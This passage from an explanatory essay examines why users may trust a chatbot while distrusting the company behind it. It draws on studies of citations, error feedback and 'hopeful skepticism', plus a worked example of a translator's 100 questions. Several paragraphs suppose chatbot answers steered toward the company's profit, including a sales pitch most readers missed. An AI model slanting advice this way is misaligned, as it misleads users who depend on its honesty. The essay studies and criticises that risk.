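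Links to sources give users something outside the chatbot to check. Citations tended to lower trust among people who inspected them. Similarly, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the evidence behind the advice in their decisions reported relying on the AI less, while people who used its explanations reported relying on it more. The evidence may have exposed weak answers, or sceptical people may look at evidence more. Checking links also takes time, and links can't help users who never open them.

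Feedback on errors had a larger effect in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Seeing the correct answers made students more resistant to a model that had always been wrong. It did not make them reject one that had always been right, though the two results come from separate experiments. Feedback helps only when users learn of the errors, and the translator may never find out that cheaper accounting software would have suited her better.

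### Good sense or a missed warning

Users who trust a chatbot more than the company behind it could be making sensible use of two kinds of evidence. If the translator combined what she has seen of the answers with what she has read about the company into one low opinion, she would reject good tax advice because of a privacy policy. The 100 questions show how much accuracy she would lose if this led her to replace the chatbot's answers with worse ones of her own.

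A user who relies on a chatbot while distrusting the company behind it may also be failing to use something she knows. She may accept the chatbot's advice about what to buy even though she believes the company puts profit ahead of its customers. Carson and colleagues recommend "hopeful skepticism" about generative AI, partly because companies market it as authoritative while disclaiming legal responsibility for its failures. On this view, users should apply their doubts about a company's incentives when they judge its chatbot's answers.

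How much this would help depends on how many answers the company's interests affect. Suppose they affect 5 of the 100 answers, and the chatbot is wrong on 3 of those. If the translator rejected only those five and got three right by herself, her total of correct answers would rise from 80 to 81. If she looked all five up in a reliable source, it would rise to 83. These gains are small, although the five answers could be the ones with the most money at stake. The gains would grow if companies sold more influence over recommendations.

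Both readings can therefore be right about the same person. She can sensibly ignore her distrust of the company when she asks about deducting rent, but it would be careless to do so when she asks which accounting software to buy. The evidence suggests people don't often make this distinction unprompted, since few of Salvi's readers noticed the sales pitch. But they can respond to a specific reason for doubt, as participants did when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed them the chatbot's instructions.

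Surveys of trust can't show how many users doubt only a chatbot's recommendations, because these users and those who doubt none of its answers could both say that they trust the chatbot and distrust its maker. To tell them apart, researchers would have to give both groups a mixture of right and wrong answers, some of which benefit the company. The discerning users would reject more of the wrong answers that benefit the company and accept as many of the right ones as the others do.
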